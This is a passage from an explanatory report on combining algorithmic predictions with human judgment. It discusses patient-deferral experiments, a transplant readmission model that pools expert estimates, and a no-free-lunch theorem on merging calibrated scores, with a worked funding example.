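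The system first chooses how many patients to defer. It then matches the rest to places so as to maximize the total confidence of the matches, and hands over the deferred patients with the places that are left. In the experiment, participants received between 5 and 20 patients and had two minutes to place them.

To find the best number to defer, the system tries different numbers and tracks the results, with a bonus for numbers it has rarely tried, much like the exploring algorithm in the hiring study. Because 0 and 20 are among the options, the best number can't do worse on average than the algorithm alone or people alone. But it may only tie with the better of the two, and the guarantee doesn't limit how long the system must experiment on real patients to find it.

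Results were best when the model deferred 18 of the 20 patients to the participants. This worked better than leaving all 20 to them, and the time limit seems to be much of the reason. Participants placed patients less well when they had too many to place, so it helped that the model handled two confident matches.

The experiment can't show that people know more than the algorithm, because it assumed this by deliberately giving the algorithm inaccurate scores and the participants accurate ones, displayed as a colour chart. The result also depended on how well the participants performed. For the best-performing 40%, the best policy was to leave them all 20 patients, so the combination added nothing. For those in the middle the best number was 15, and for the weakest 40% it was again 18. Arnaiz-Rodriguez and colleagues had expected the weakest group to do best with fewer patients, but the algorithm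 performed slightly worse than even that group.

### A centaur for transplant patients

Saghafian, who argues for centaurs in the narrow sense, has also helped to build one, with Dean, Orfanoudaki and colleagues. *Algorithm, Human, or the Centaur* describes their work on predicting which patients will be readmitted within 30 days of going home after a kidney, liver or heart transplant. Their data cover 1,537 transplants at the Mayo Clinic in Arizona, and 23% of the patients were readmitted. The best purely algorithmic model gave a higher risk to a patient who was readmitted than to one who was not 84% of the time.

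The researchers then asked the hospital's medical staff to estimate the risk for 83 of these patients, which produced 125 estimates. They fitted a simple formula that predicts what an expert would say about any patient, and added its output to the main model's inputs. They report that this centaur predicted readmissions better than either the experts or the best algorithm, although the experts were less accurate than the algorithm.

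This is an unusual form of pooling because no expert looks at new patients. It takes almost no expert time, so an organisation could use it to improve the scores that a deferral policy depends on.

It is less clear why the combination works. Dean and colleagues prove that only the part of the experts' input that the model couldn't have predicted from the patient's data can help, and only if that part is related to the model's errors. But in their study the experts saw the same data as the model, and their input was a formula calculated from those data, so it couldn't have included a doctor's impression of a new patient. A more likely explanation is that 1,537 cases are few for a flexible model, and a rough summary of how experts weigh the risks helped guide what it learned. If so, the benefit should shrink as the hospital collects more data.

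### Why no rule is safe without outcome data

Peng, Garg and Kleinberg (2025) show in *A No Free Lunch Theorem for Human-AI Collaboration* that almost any fixed rule for turning the model's and the panel's calibrated probabilities into a yes-or-no decision will, in some situations, do worse than the less accurate of the two. The only exceptions are rules that essentially always follow the same party.

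An example shows how this can happen. Two funders each have 200 applications. In both cases the model gives every application either 0.9 or 0.4, and so does the panel:

| Model's score | Panel's estimate | Applications | Deserving, funder A | Deserving, funder B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.9 | 0.9 | 90 | 90 | 80 |
| 0.9 | 0.4 | 10 | 0 | 10 |
| 0.4 | 0.9 | 10 | 0 | 10 |
| 0.4 | 0.4 | 90 | 40 | 30 |

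The model and the panel are perfectly calibrated for both funders. Of the 100 applications that each rates at 0.9, 90 are deserving, and of the 100 that each rates at 0.4, 40 are. If either decides alone, approving applications it rates at 0.9 and rejecting those it rates at 0.4, it makes 50 errors.

If the model decides the applications it scores at 0.9, where it is confident, and defers those it scores at 0.4 to the panel, funder B's errors fall to 40, but funder A's rise to 60. For funder A, every application on which the model and the panel disagree is undeserving, so the panel makes a mistake whenever it overturns the model's rejection. The scores don't distinguish the two funders, so telling them apart requires counting outcomes separately for each pairing of score and estimate.

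Under a deferral policy, funder A would at least find this out, because it would fund the ten applications that the panel approved against the model's score and see them all fail. CoMatch can offer a guarantee for the same reason, since its rule changes with the results.

Under the theorem, collaboration is safe only when one party decides every case except those where the other is certain. This works because a calibrated party is never wrong when it gives a probability of exactly 0 or 1. Few models or panels can justify such certainty, but an expert who notices that an applicant has died, or that a scan belongs to a different patient, comes close.

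The problem goes away under a stronger form of calibration, in which the scores match frequencies separately at each level of the panel's confidence, as in the four rows of the table. *Human-Aligned Calibration for AI-Assisted Decision Making* (2023), by Corvelo Benz and Gomez-Rodriguez, two of CoMatch's designers, makes a related argument about advice. With ordinary calibration, the best policy may require a person to trust a less confident prediction more than a more confident one. This is unnecessary if the scores are also calibrated at each level of the person's confidence. The stronger calibration needs more data. With ten levels of score and ten levels of panel confidence, the funder has 100 groups of applications to check instead of ten, and the groups in which panel and model disagree sharply will have the fewest cases.

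### What remains as models improve

A better model leaves fewer errors for the panel to correct and makes them harder to find. In the example at the start of this section, the model was wrong on 15 of 100 applications, and a rule could beat it by picking the right side in at least 18 of 29 disagreements, or 62%. Suppose a new model is wrong on only 5, while the panel is still wrong on 20 and the errors are still independent. They now disagree on 23 applications, and the panel is right on only 4 of them. To beat the model, a rule has to pick the right side in at least 20 of the 23, or 87%.

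The gain from pooling also shrinks as the model improves. In an ordinary linear regression, adding an expert's judgment removes a fraction r² of the model's remaining squared error, where r is the correlation between the model's errors and the part of the judgment that the model couldn't have predicted. If r stays at 0.3, the judgment removes 9% of that error, so halving the error halves the gain. In practice r will probably fall too, because a better model has often learned some of what the expert knew.

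The evidence mostly suggests that deferral adds less when the model is stronger. For the fact-checkers, the estimated gain over the model alone nearly disappeared with a leading model of 2026. In Dhaka, deferral could improve all the X-ray systems except the two most accurate. The results in the meta-analysis, however, improved over time, from −0.56 for papers published in 2020 to +0.11 for those from the first half of 2023. Vaccaro and colleagues think this may reflect more attention to the design of the collaboration. All of those papers predate current models.

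Experts keep an advantage longest where they have facts that the model lacks, but the model can be given those facts later. The Colorado algorithm did not use the new allegation because nobody uploaded the text of the calls to the state's servers. If a county uploaded that text, a language model could process it, and the teams' advantage might then be smaller.

*Better Together* concludes instead that it may be essential to restrict what the algorithm sees, so that people keep an area where they clearly know more. That could make sense where the law reserves the decision for people, since a simpler tool may be easier to use well and may keep them alert. But it also makes complementarity easier to achieve by weakening the model that the combination has to beat. Suppose a restricted model makes 20 errors in 100 decisions alone and 12 with the panel's help, while an unrestricted one makes 8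 alone and the panel can't improve on it. Only the restricted model shows complementarity, but a funder that chooses it will make 50% more errors.
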